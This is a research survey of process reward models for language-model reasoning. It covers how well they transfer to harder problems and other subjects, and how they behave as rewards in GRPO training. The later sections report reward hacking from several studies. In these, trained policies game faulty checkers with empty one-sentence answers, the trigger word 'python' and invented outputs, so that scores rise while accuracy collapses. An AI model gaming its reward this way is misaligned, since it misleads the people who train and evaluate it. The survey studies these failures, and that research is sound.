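Leading models now solve most of MATH, and its level 5 problems are no longer hard for them. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues noted that GPT-5 Pro scored above 96.5% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for students who do well in the AMC. Researchers have since studied judging with stronger models and harder problems, but none of the studies described here repeats Sun and colleagues' design, which trains a PRM only on step labels from easy problems and tests it on much harder ones.

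Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, studied what a judge learns from easy labels. Their judge was a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained it on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell correct from incorrect GSM8K solutions. In some tests they changed one solution in each pair, chosen at random, by adding exclamation marks, switching the tense or having a character in the prompt agree with it. None of these changes affects whether the mathematics is right, yet accuracy fell when the added feature was conspicuous enough. The other methods they tried, including ones that use no labels, were not reliable either. A PRM trained on thousands of marked solutions is very different from this probe, but it could make the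 same kind of mistake if, say, tidy formatting correlated with correctness in its easy training problems and not in the hard ones.

Problem difficulty and solver strength seem to affect judges differently. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, judges recognised correct solutions less often as problems got harder, but their success at rejecting wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. When stronger models wrote the solutions, judges were much worse at catching errors and only slightly better at recognising correct solutions. These judges were general-purpose models without special training as PRMs, but the finding helps distinguish prompt shift from response shift. Harder prompts mainly make judges reject more correct solutions, whereas responses from a stronger policy make them accept a larger share of the wrong ones.

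The same judge therefore helps a weak policy more than a strong one. When GPT-4o filtered the solutions, the accuracy gap between the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 shrank by 75.7%. This fits the results in Math-Shepherd, where the PRM improved on majority voting until reinforcement learning strengthened the policy.

For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten olympiads and similar competitions held since 2024. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. Experts spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions, and judged 780 of those steps wrong.

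The best public PRM on ProcessBench, a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has an F1 score of 78.3 on that benchmark for finding the first error, but scored only 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 32.5 on *Hard2Verify*, so the larger size helped little. When the task was to judge every step separately, the larger PRM's accuracies on correct and wrong steps had an average of 55.8% and a harmonic mean of 35.5%. These figures imply that one accuracy was 89.5% and the other 22.1%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges mark nearly every step as correct, so the lower figure must be for wrong steps, meaning the PRM missed nearly four in five of them.

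Part of this failure comes from the marking rules. The experts counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake, whereas PRM training usually ignores everything after the first error. This difference makes the step-by-step figures look worse than they should, but does not affect the results for finding the first error. The experts also rejected steps that were true but insufficiently justified, and training on problems with short answers does little to teach a PRM to do this. The fall from 78.3 to 37.3 therefore reflects harder problems, stronger solvers and a stricter standard of correctness, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

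General-purpose models did much better under the same rules. GPT-5 scored 69.7 at finding the first error, and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, scored 60.6. They have an advantage over an ordinary PRM, which has to score a step as soon as it has read it, because they can first work through the argument in writing and spend more computation on steps that look doubtful.

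## From mathematics to other subjects

A PRM trained on easy algebra and used on hard algebra stays within mathematics. Many unlabelled prompts come from other subjects, such as law or biology, which have almost no public step labels. A mathematical PRM might still help there if it has learned something general about sound reasoning.

### Mathematical PRMs on law and history

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested public mathematical PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a collection of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. They took up to 150 questions per subject and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, write the solutions. To test each PRM, they held a vote among 16 solutions per question and weighted each solution by the lowest score the PRM gave any of its steps. The table gives the accuracy of majority voting in ten of the subjects and the percentage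 points that each PRM added. The last column is for VersaPRM, which Zeng and colleagues trained on all 14 subjects.

| Subject | Majority voting | Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Engineering | 51.7% | −0.6 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| Computer science | 55.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
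| Business | 61.3% | +0.9 | +1.7 | +3.2 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 | +7.9 |

The Qwen PRM, trained on PRM800K, added 4.8 points in mathematics but only 0.7 over the other 13 subjects together. The contrast is clearest in law, where the Qwen PRM added 0.35 points, or half a question out of 145, while VersaPRM added the equivalent of 11 to 12 questions. (The paper's abstract gives the Qwen PRM's gain in law as 1.3 points, but its full table lists that gain under Math-Shepherd.) With so few questions per subject, a difference of a point or so between two subjects means little.

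Weighted voting can also hide how bad a PRM's scores are. If a PRM gave every solution the same score, weighted voting would pick the same answers as majority voting. The public mathematical PRMs failed to beat majority voting outside mathematics when used with best-of-n, which relies on the scores alone. This was true even on the group of subjects that includes physics, chemistry, engineering and computer science.

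An earlier paper, *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), reports a similar problem with a PRM trained on step labels in mathematics and outcome labels in other subjects. The PRM consistently beat an ORM at choosing the best of 64 solutions to MATH problems, but results were mixed in other subjects. The 9-billion-parameter PRM beat the ORM on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and lost to it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The 32-billion-parameter PRM did the reverse.

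### Labels for fourteen subjects

To train VersaPRM, Zeng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to generate 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. They then used the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to find the first bad step, if any, in each solution. Its prompt included the reference answer and defined a bad step as one that was wrong, hard to verify, off topic or unproductive. Steps after the first bad one did not count, as is usual in PRM training. Of the 84,098 solutions left after filtering, 47,163 had a step labelled bad.

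Zeng and colleagues checked by hand one passed and two flagged solutions for each of 30 questions. They agreed with the labeller on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had flagged. They then removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the instructions. Agreement fell to 7% (2 of 30) on the solutions originally passed and to 62% on those originally flagged, apparently because the labeller now flagged almost everything. Since they removed both at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the missing answers. Llama-3.1-70B also dates from 2024, and a stronger model might rely less on the answers.

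VersaPRM's training data included labelled law questions from the same collection as the test, so its gain in law does not show transfer to a subject without labels. The result still shows that labels from many subjects are useful, and a control experiment supports this. Zeng and colleagues trained two PRMs on equal amounts of MMLU-Pro data, one on mathematics questions only and the other on a random mixture of subjects. Both had seen the question format, but the PRM trained on the mixture did better in other subjects and even slightly better in mathematics.

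Other subjects may not need step labels at all. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four kinds of reward model across 14 domains. Among models that output a score directly, ORMs did as well as PRMs. Among generative models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict, the PRM was not competitive, while the ORM produced significant gains in every domain. Most of the earlier evidence for PRMs came from mathematics and closely related subjects.

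### From mathematics to code

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*. They trained one PRM on mathematics and another on programming problems, both starting from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They then used each PRM to pick the best of eight programs, or the best of four when the policy was QwQ-32B-Preview. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over four programming benchmarks.

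| Policy | One sample | Majority voting | Mathematical PRM | Code PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The paper reports an average gain of 4% from the mathematical PRM. The average gain across all twelve combinations of policy and benchmark is 4.7 points over a single sample but only 2.7 points over majority voting, the baseline that Zeng and colleagues used.

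The mathematical PRM also finished 0.9 points ahead of the PRM trained on code. Weak code labels could explain this lead as well as strong transfer could. Language models wrote and labelled the solutions in the code training set. The mathematical data drew partly on the human labels in PRM800K, and Chen and colleagues filtered them by keeping only steps where several models agreed on the location of the error.

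Chen and colleagues suggest that PRMs prefer responses with similar underlying reasoning patterns, whatever the subject. To test this, they measured how strongly each weight $\theta_i$ of a reference model is involved in processing a response,

$$A_i=\left|\theta_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta_i}\right|,$$

where $F$ is the model's output. They then compared the resulting vectors for mathematical and programming responses. The similarity was 26.75 for unselected responses in both subjects and 30.95 when a PRM had selected the responses in both.

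The two intermediate figures weaken this explanation. The similarity was 29.07 when a PRM selected only the mathematical responses and 29.42 when one selected only the programming responses. Selecting on one side therefore raised the similarity by 2.3 or 2.7 points, even though the responses on the other side were ordinary. If these two effects added up, selecting on both sides would give 31.7, slightly more than the 30.95 observed, so there is no sign of a pattern that only the selected responses share.

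A simpler explanation is that PRMs select correct and clearly written responses, and that these are more typical of what the model writes in any subject. Ruling this out would require comparing the selected responses with equally correct ones that the PRM did not select. Chen and colleagues also show an example in which the PRM gives higher scores to passages that reconsider earlier work. Because the final answer is correct, the example doesn't show whether the PRM would also reward such passages in a wrong solution.

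### How much of the gain survives

Neither study measures how much worse a PRM performs on new data, because that requires comparing it with a PRM trained equally well on the target data. *MASPRM* (Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues, 2025) provides such a comparison. Its policy is a small team of language-model agents with different roles, which pass messages to one another until one gives the final answer. MASPRM scores the conversation after each message. A search procedure uses these scores to decide which conversations to continue, while the baseline uses the agents' probabilities for their messages. Yazdani and colleagues trained the scorer on final outcomes from one dataset and tested it, without retraining, on a related one.

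A natural measure of transfer is the fraction of the native scorer's gain over the baseline that the transferred scorer keeps. This has the same form as Hase and colleagues' "supervision gap recovered" metric. A scorer trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH keeps $(47.9-42.5)/(51.8-42.5)$, or 58%, of the gain.

| Trained on | Tested on | Baseline | Transferred | Native | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
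| GSM8K | MATH | 42.5 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 58% |
| MATH | GSM8K | 62.5 | 73.6 | 82.9 | 54% |
| MMLU | LogiQA | 36.5 | 41.8 | 45.5 | 59% |
| LogiQA | MMLU | 60.5 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 59% |

MMLU is the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and LogiQA tests logical reasoning about short texts. All four pairs keep between 54% and 59% of the gain. However, the two datasets in each pair are similar, and the table has no results for moving from mathematics to general knowledge, where the loss would probably be larger. These models also guide a search among several agents, so the percentages may not hold for a PRM that reranks finished solutions.

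Some of the gain may also come from the scorer's size, since it has 7 billion parameters and the agents have only 1.5 billion. An ORM of the same size is a fairer comparison. Trained on the target dataset and guiding the same search, it reached 46.2% on MATH, 68.4% on GSM8K, 41.4% on LogiQA and 67.1% on MMLU. The transferred scorer beat it on all four, though its 0.4-point lead on LogiQA could be chance. For guiding this kind of search, training on scores for intermediate messages from a neighbouring dataset was therefore at least as useful as training on outcome scores from the target dataset.

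When Yazdani and colleagues also tested a response shift by replacing the Qwen agents with agents based on Llama 3.2, the scorer still improved on the baseline by 8.7 to 13.0 points, depending on the dataset.

### Checking whether steps follow

If mathematical PRMs fail in law because they lack legal knowledge, one remedy is to train them on something that depends less on the subject. *ContextPRM* (2025) tries to do this by training a PRM to judge whether each step follows from the one before it. This PRM receives only the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary PRM also receives all the earlier steps. For the first step, the question takes the place of the previous step.

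The researchers kept VersaPRM's training solutions and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, relabel them under a new standard. A step was bad if it misread the problem, did not follow logically, led the argument off course or contained a factual or calculation error. The new labeller found an error in 25% of the solutions that the old one had marked as error-free. Where the old labeller had found an error, the new one placed the first error earlier in 57% of solutions.

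In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, ContextPRM improved on majority voting by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM in the same tests. Zeng and colleagues measured a gain of 3.3 for VersaPRM in their own tests with 16 solutions per question. Compared with VersaPRM, the new labels alone added 0.8 points, the new input format alone added 1.1, and both together added 4.3. In mathematics, ContextPRM did 2.2 points worse than VersaPRM.

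The researchers also trained versions on one subject at a time, which comes closer to testing transfer to subjects without labels. Training only on psychology gave an average gain of 3.6 points over majority voting, compared with 3.4 for philosophy, 1.7 for physics and 1.2 for history. The researchers attribute the difference to psychology and philosophy questions depending more on logic, and physics and history questions more on knowledge. This classification seems a little ad hoc, especially for physics and psychology. They also suggest that non-mathematical data taught the model more because the starting PRM had already seen so much mathematics, which would explain the physics result just as well.

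The obvious objection is that a coherent argument can be false. In a legal question that the paper uses as an example, three friends get into a fight with a sports fan at a football game, and one of them hits him over the head with a bottle. The fan doesn't know which one did it, and sues the man who had punched him. According to one solution, he can't recover damages because he can't prove that this man swung the bottle. This follows well enough, but the expected answer is that he can recover damages, because the three men were acting in concert. ContextPRM and VersaPRM both gave the line containing the mistake a score of 0.98. At the next line, where the solution drew its conclusion, ContextPRM's score fell to 0.49, while VersaPRM's fell only to 0.89.

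False opening statements are particularly hard to detect because there is no earlier step for them to contradict. ContextPRM gave a score of 0.99 to a first step stating that forced-choice ratings eliminate a statistical problem, although according to the paper they often create it.

But ContextPRM does catch some plain factual errors. In one solution, a step wrongly names biotin instead of riboflavin as the vitamin the body needs to break down fatty acids by beta-oxidation. ContextPRM scored that step 0.01, while VersaPRM scored it 0.98. Nothing in the previous step contradicts the claim about biotin, so coherence alone can't explain the low score. ContextPRM must be using some knowledge of the subject, and its training labels do still count factual errors as bad steps. Its success is therefore weak evidence that logical flow can be judged separately from facts. ContextPRM also considers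 only a small part of the solution at a time, so it can't detect when step seven contradicts step two.

### Reward models for code and conversation

Studies from 2026 test whether a learned reward can replace checking responses to new prompts, but their reward models score whole responses, so they bear only indirectly on PRMs. In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on pairs of programs for the same problem, one that passed every test and one that failed at least one. They then used it for reinforcement learning without running any tests. As a safeguard, they gave programs with broken syntax a reward of zero.

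Training on 44,000 problems raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter policy on four programming benchmarks from 25.0% to 39.6%. The paper presents this gain as the result of training without test cases, but 24,000 of the problems did have tests, and Zhu and colleagues had used those same problems to train the reward model. Reinforcement learning on those 24,000 problems alone, with the same reward model, had already reached 38.6%, compared with 37.0% when real tests supplied the reward. The 20,000 new problems without tests therefore added about one point. On the full set, training with Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model, collapsed as responses grew ever longer, and training with AceCodeRM, a reward model specialised in code, made the policy steadily worse.

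CodeScaler also shows some transfer in the opposite direction, from code to mathematics. Zhu and colleagues trained it only on code, but it scored 79.9% in mathematics on a benchmark that tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, compared with 75.0% for Skywork-Reward-V2. In conversation, CodeScaler scored 83.0% and Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 80.6%.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the training prompts and the reward separately. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy either on 5,000 mathematics problems with reference answers or on 5,000 conversational prompts without them, scored by another version of Skywork-Reward-V2. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the mathematics problems and to 79.2% with the conversational prompts. Results on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, were also close, at 82.9%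 and 82.3%. Training on the mathematics problems gave better results on the hardest competition questions (14.3% against 11.7%), while training with the reward model gave a far higher win rate on one conversation benchmark (61% against 30%).

This is encouraging for training without labels, but it is weak evidence that the reward model judges mathematics accurately. Most of the training prompts in the conversational run were not mathematical, and 1,000 of them were enough to reach 76.4% on MATH500. The policy probably had much of the ability already, as Hase and colleagues argued for their solvers. If so, a rise in mathematical accuracy doesn't prove that a reward model scores mathematical solutions soundly.

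Step scores for open-ended prompts are also hard to produce because there is often no correct answer to work backwards from. In *OpenPRM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use existing ORMs instead. They sample many responses to a prompt, merge similar sentences into a tree, and give each sentence the average ORM score of all the responses that pass through it. This needs no reference answer, but averaging can't remove the ORM's consistent errors, so a sentence that it always overrates will still get a high label.

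### Why the results differ

Distance from mathematics explains some of the disagreement, though a subject's name is only a rough guide to that distance. The Qwen PRM's gains were as large in business as in engineering, and larger than in computer science, possibly because many business questions are calculations. Programming tasks have a more important similarity to mathematics, in that the problem states most of what a solver needs and the solver derives the rest.

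A legal answer often depends on a rule that the question doesn't state. A PRM can recognise a false rule only if the language model it was built from has learned the correct one. Zeng and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They trained a PRM from a general-purpose Llama model on PRM800K, the dataset also used to train the mathematically specialised Qwen PRM. The Qwen PRM gained more in mathematics (4.8 points against 3.0), while the Llama PRM gained more in the other subjects (1.1 against 0.7). The difference in the other subjects is small, but starting from Qwen also gave worse results than starting from Llama when they trained on all 14 subjects.

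The style of the responses probably matters too. A PRM that rewards visible checking, or one that barely uses the question, could do well on long derivations, where careful work tends to show in the text. It would have much less evidence to use in the biotin example, where a four-line solution depends on one confident assertion. But style can't explain everything, because Zeng and colleagues used the same policy and answer format for every subject and still found a large gap between mathematics and law.

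The last difference is the strength of the baseline. Majority voting works well on multiple-choice questions, where solutions can agree on a letter, but less well on programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. A PRM therefore has an easier baseline to beat on programs. Even there, the mathematical PRM's lead over majority voting shrank from more than 4 points with the weakest policy to about 1 with the strongest, although the strongest also had fewer samples. A strong baseline can't explain poor results in law, where majority voting was right on only 36% of the questions and VersaPRM scored almost 8 points higher using the same solutions.

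## Training a model against a fixed process reward model

When a PRM only reranks solutions, a scoring mistake affects one answer. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns to produce more of the solutions that the PRM scores highly, so a type of error that the PRM fails to penalise can spread from a few solutions to most of them. The PRM usually stays fixed during training because updating it would take new labels.

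### How GRPO uses scores

Most recent experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe it as a loop of four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of solutions to one problem.
2. The reward model gives each solution a score, $r_i$.
3. GRPO converts each score into an advantage, $A_i=(r_i-\bar r)/\sigma_r$, where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores.
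4. GRPO adjusts the policy so that solutions with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

Most versions also limit the size of each adjustment and penalise the policy for moving far from its starting point.

Suppose a PRM passes three of eight solutions, scoring them 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each passing solution has an advantage of +1.29 and each failing one −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Advantages depend only on how scores compare within the group, so halving every score would change nothing, as with reranking.

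### Why an imperfect PRM can still teach

If $a$ and $b$ are again the rates at which a PRM passes correct and wrong solutions, the average reward is $a$ for a correct solution and $b$ for a wrong one. After GRPO's rescaling, correct solutions have an average lead of $(a-b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Rad and colleagues show that, in an idealised version of GRPO with learning rate $\eta$, the policy's accuracy $p$ on a problem changes at the rate

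$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Accuracy rises when $a > b$ and falls when $a < b$. Errors that reduce $a - b$ but leave it positive only slow learning.

This is more encouraging than the earlier calculation with $a=0.9$ and $b=0.2$, in which only 19% of the passing solutions were correct on problems that the policy solved 5% of the time. GRPO also learns from the solutions that fail. Most wrong solutions fail, and the push away from them outweighs the push towards the wrong ones that pass. Progress would still be slow, because the formula gives a rate about 24 times lower at 5% accuracy than at 50%. At 0% the rate is zero, even with a perfect reward model, because there are no correct solutions to reinforce.

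Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and corrupting the test results at random. Accuracy rose when $a$ exceeded $b$ and fell when $b$ exceeded $a$. Even when accuracy rose, the noise reduced how much the model improved in a fixed amount of training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the model reached 20.8% accuracy with clean results. With a gap of 0.3 between $a$ and $b$, it reached 16.0% when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances.

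### How training can favour wrong solutions

The formula treats all wrong solutions alike, but a PRM may reliably reject some kinds of mistake and reliably accept others. Suppose that 60% of a policy's solutions are correct, and these pass at a rate of 0.9. Another 39% contain ordinary mistakes and pass at a rate of 0.18. The last 1% contain a mistake that the PRM always accepts. The average pass rate for wrong solutions is 0.2, as before.

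Now let each round of training multiply the share of each kind of solution by $e$ to the power of its pass rate, and rescale the shares to add up to 100%. (This is simpler than GRPO, which strengthens rare solutions more slowly.)

| Round | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Always-accepted mistake | Pass rate, all solutions | $a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 62% | 0.70 |
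| 5 | 95.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 89% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 89.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 91% | −0.10 |
| 40 | 52.4% | 0.0% | 47.6% | 95% | −0.10 |
| 60 | 12.9% | 0.0% | 87.1% | 99% | −0.10 |

Accuracy rises to 96% and then collapses, while the pass rate rises throughout. The formula still holds, but $b$ changes as the policy changes. Once training has removed the ordinary mistakes, the PRM accepts nearly every remaining wrong solution, so $b$ overtakes $a$. Measuring $a$ and $b$ before training would not have predicted the collapse.

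The favoured mistake takes over here only because it passes more often than correct solutions do. With a pass rate of 0.85, it would have died out. But if the policy writes almost no correct solutions, a favoured mistake only has to score higher than the other mistakes to take over.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced such effects deliberately. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy dropped the format and eventually did about as well as with a perfect checker. False acceptances did more harm. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving.

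Other checkers accepted any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. The policy had started to write code-like text followed by an invented output, such as −33.0534 for the sum above instead of 79.637. The harm depended on how often the policy already used the word and how much reward the word added. Egashira and colleagues also found that the initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted near-misses unevenly around the right answer could cause a collapse, while a version that accepted them evenly made strictly more errors but caused only a plateau.

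Faulty rewards do not always lead to this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on policies from three model families trained against programming tests that passed some incorrect programs. The share of such programs did not grow in any family, and it shrank in one. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. A trainer can look for gaps in a set of program tests by reading them, but gaps in a PRM are harder to find because they lie somewhere in its billions of parameters.

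### Earlier experience with learned rewards

Reward models for chat had shown the same pattern years before. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model as a substitute for human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then trained policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with

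$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two) and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Further training past that point makes the policy worse. With unlabelled prompts a trainer sees only the smaller model's score, which shows no peak.

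DeepSeek had this problem in mind when it trained its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025. It used GRPO with rewards from reference answers and program tests, and its report lists PRMs among the unsuccessful attempts for three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels are too expensive at scale. Finally, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, so it has to be retrained, which takes more resources. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for reranking and for guiding a search.

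*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), similarly concludes that PRMs are often better than ORMs for choosing between solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewards for whole solutions can work better.

### Two PRMs on competition problems

The clearest failures appear in Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), *Reward Under Attack*. Before any training, they altered questions and solutions from ProcessBench and measured how much the scores of two 7-billion-parameter PRMs changed. Scores run from 0 to 1.

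| Alteration | Qwen PRM, mean change | Skywork PRM, mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Substitute an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add a false assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |

A small drop in score when the question is missing is not necessarily a fault, since a reader can check much of a derivation without it. But a solution paired with an unrelated question never deserves a high score. The paper's results on that test conflict. In its table, the Qwen PRM's scores change more, but according to its text and histograms, the Skywork PRM's scores usually drop by about 0.8 and the Qwen PRM's hardly change. Either way, at least one of the PRMs often gave a high score to the solution of a different problem.

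The Qwen PRM's scores changed most when the numbers in the question contradicted those in the solution. The scores seem to depend on whether the parts of a text agree with one another, so removing the question removes a possible source of contradiction. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu et al., 2025) had already described this behaviour. In its tests, removing the problem statement barely changed the scores, while altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them a lot. "Causality" here means that the solution follows from the problem.

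Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with PRM scores as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. With the Qwen PRM, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. By then the policy answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen PRM checks for wrong steps, and this sentence contains no mathematics that could be wrong.

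With the Skywork PRM, the policy wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. To find out how much of the higher score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics. On AIME problems from 2025, the average score was 0.246 for the original policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared was

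$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%.$$

Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the rewriting alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but accuracy was so low that this remainder can hardly reflect better mathematics. It may come from features of the content that the PRM scores highly even in wrong solutions.

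Training was very likely to fail with this policy and these problems. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one problem. A policy with 2% accuracy on a problem would produce a correct solution in only 15% of groups of eight. Even training with reference answers might have improved this policy little, and the paper doesn't include such a run. The low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against PRMs in general, and a policy with more correct solutions to reinforce might have improved for a while before failing. The rising scores are stronger evidence, because they show that both PRMs gave high marks to wrong or empty solutions.

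Accuracy can collapse even when the policy starts from a much higher level. In a run reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 71.1% of GSM8K problems before training, but only 31.2% after training with a PRM's scores as the reward for whole solutions.

### Confidence as a reward

Rewarding a policy for its own confidence also avoids the need for reference answers. *PRISM* (Ghimire, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three such rewards. Two were based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. The third, self-certainty, measures how far the policy's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution. All three are easy to compute for any prompt.

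When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on problems from MATH, its accuracy rose sharply in the first pass through the data under all three rewards. It then fell over 300 steps, or about six passes. The policies trained on the entropy rewards failed first, repeating the same line over and over. The policy trained on self-certainty began adding new questions to its answers. After correctly finding a remainder of 23 in one problem, it went on to calculate the eigenvectors of a matrix, which the problem did not ask for. Confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy during training, so a trainer could not have used it to decide when to stop.

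Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) explain in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* that if a policy is confident in a wrong answer, the reward makes it even more confident. Rewarding agreement with the majority answer has the same weakness when most samples make the same mistake.

### Combining confidence with a PRM

Ghimire and colleagues used GenPRM, a separate model that writes out an analysis before judging each step and can also write and run code to check it (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *GenPRM*). GenPRM's training labels are stricter than the hard Monte Carlo labels in *Math-Shepherd*. Zhao and colleagues estimated the chance of reaching the right answer before and after each step, and marked the step good only if the chance afterwards was at least 80% of the chance before. A step that lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.3 keeps only 60% of it and counts as bad, although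 a hard label would call it good. They also discarded every solution where a language model's labels differed from these, which removed about half of the solutions.

Ghimire and colleagues had GenPRM assess each solution in one go, to save computation, and also judge whether it gave an answer at all. The reward is

$$r=\frac{2mc}{m+c},$$

where $m$ is the lowest step score and $c$ the score for completeness. An unobjectionable opening sentence with $m=0.9$ but $c=0.1$ earns only 0.18, so the one-sentence response that defeated the Qwen PRM should do badly here.

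With this reward alone, the 3-billion-parameter policy's accuracy in training rose and then dropped suddenly while the PRM score continued to increase. The policy had stopped putting its final answer in a box, as its instructions required, and the automatic checker counted every unboxed answer as wrong. Part of the drop was therefore a failure of format, which GenPRM had no reason to penalise. Self-certainty, for its part, encouraged boxed answers. The PRISM method adds the two advantages together:

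$$A=\gamma A^{\mathrm{SC}}+A^{\mathrm{PRM}}.$$

Here $A^{\mathrm{SC}}$ comes from the self-certainty reward and $A^{\mathrm{PRM}}$ from GenPRM, each scaled within its group. $\gamma$ sets the weight of self-certainty. The table shows accuracy after training. Minerva Math is a set of university-level quantitative problems.

| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
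| 3B | Before training | 68.6% | 57.8% | 9.6% |
| 3B | Reference answers | 84.6% | 67.2% | 25.7% |
| 3B | Self-certainty | 1.1% | 12.4% | 0.4% |
| 3B | PRM | 74.6% | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| 3B | PRM and self-certainty | 82.3% | 63.6% | 29.4% |
| 7B | Before training | 57.1% | 61.4% | 12.1% |
| 7B | Reference answers | 67.9% | 72.0% | 34.2% |
| 7B | Self-certainty | 46.6% | 69.8% | 36.8% |
| 7B | PRM | 51.4% | 58.0% | 20.2% |
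| 7B | PRM and self-certainty | 84.3% | 73.2% | 37.9% |

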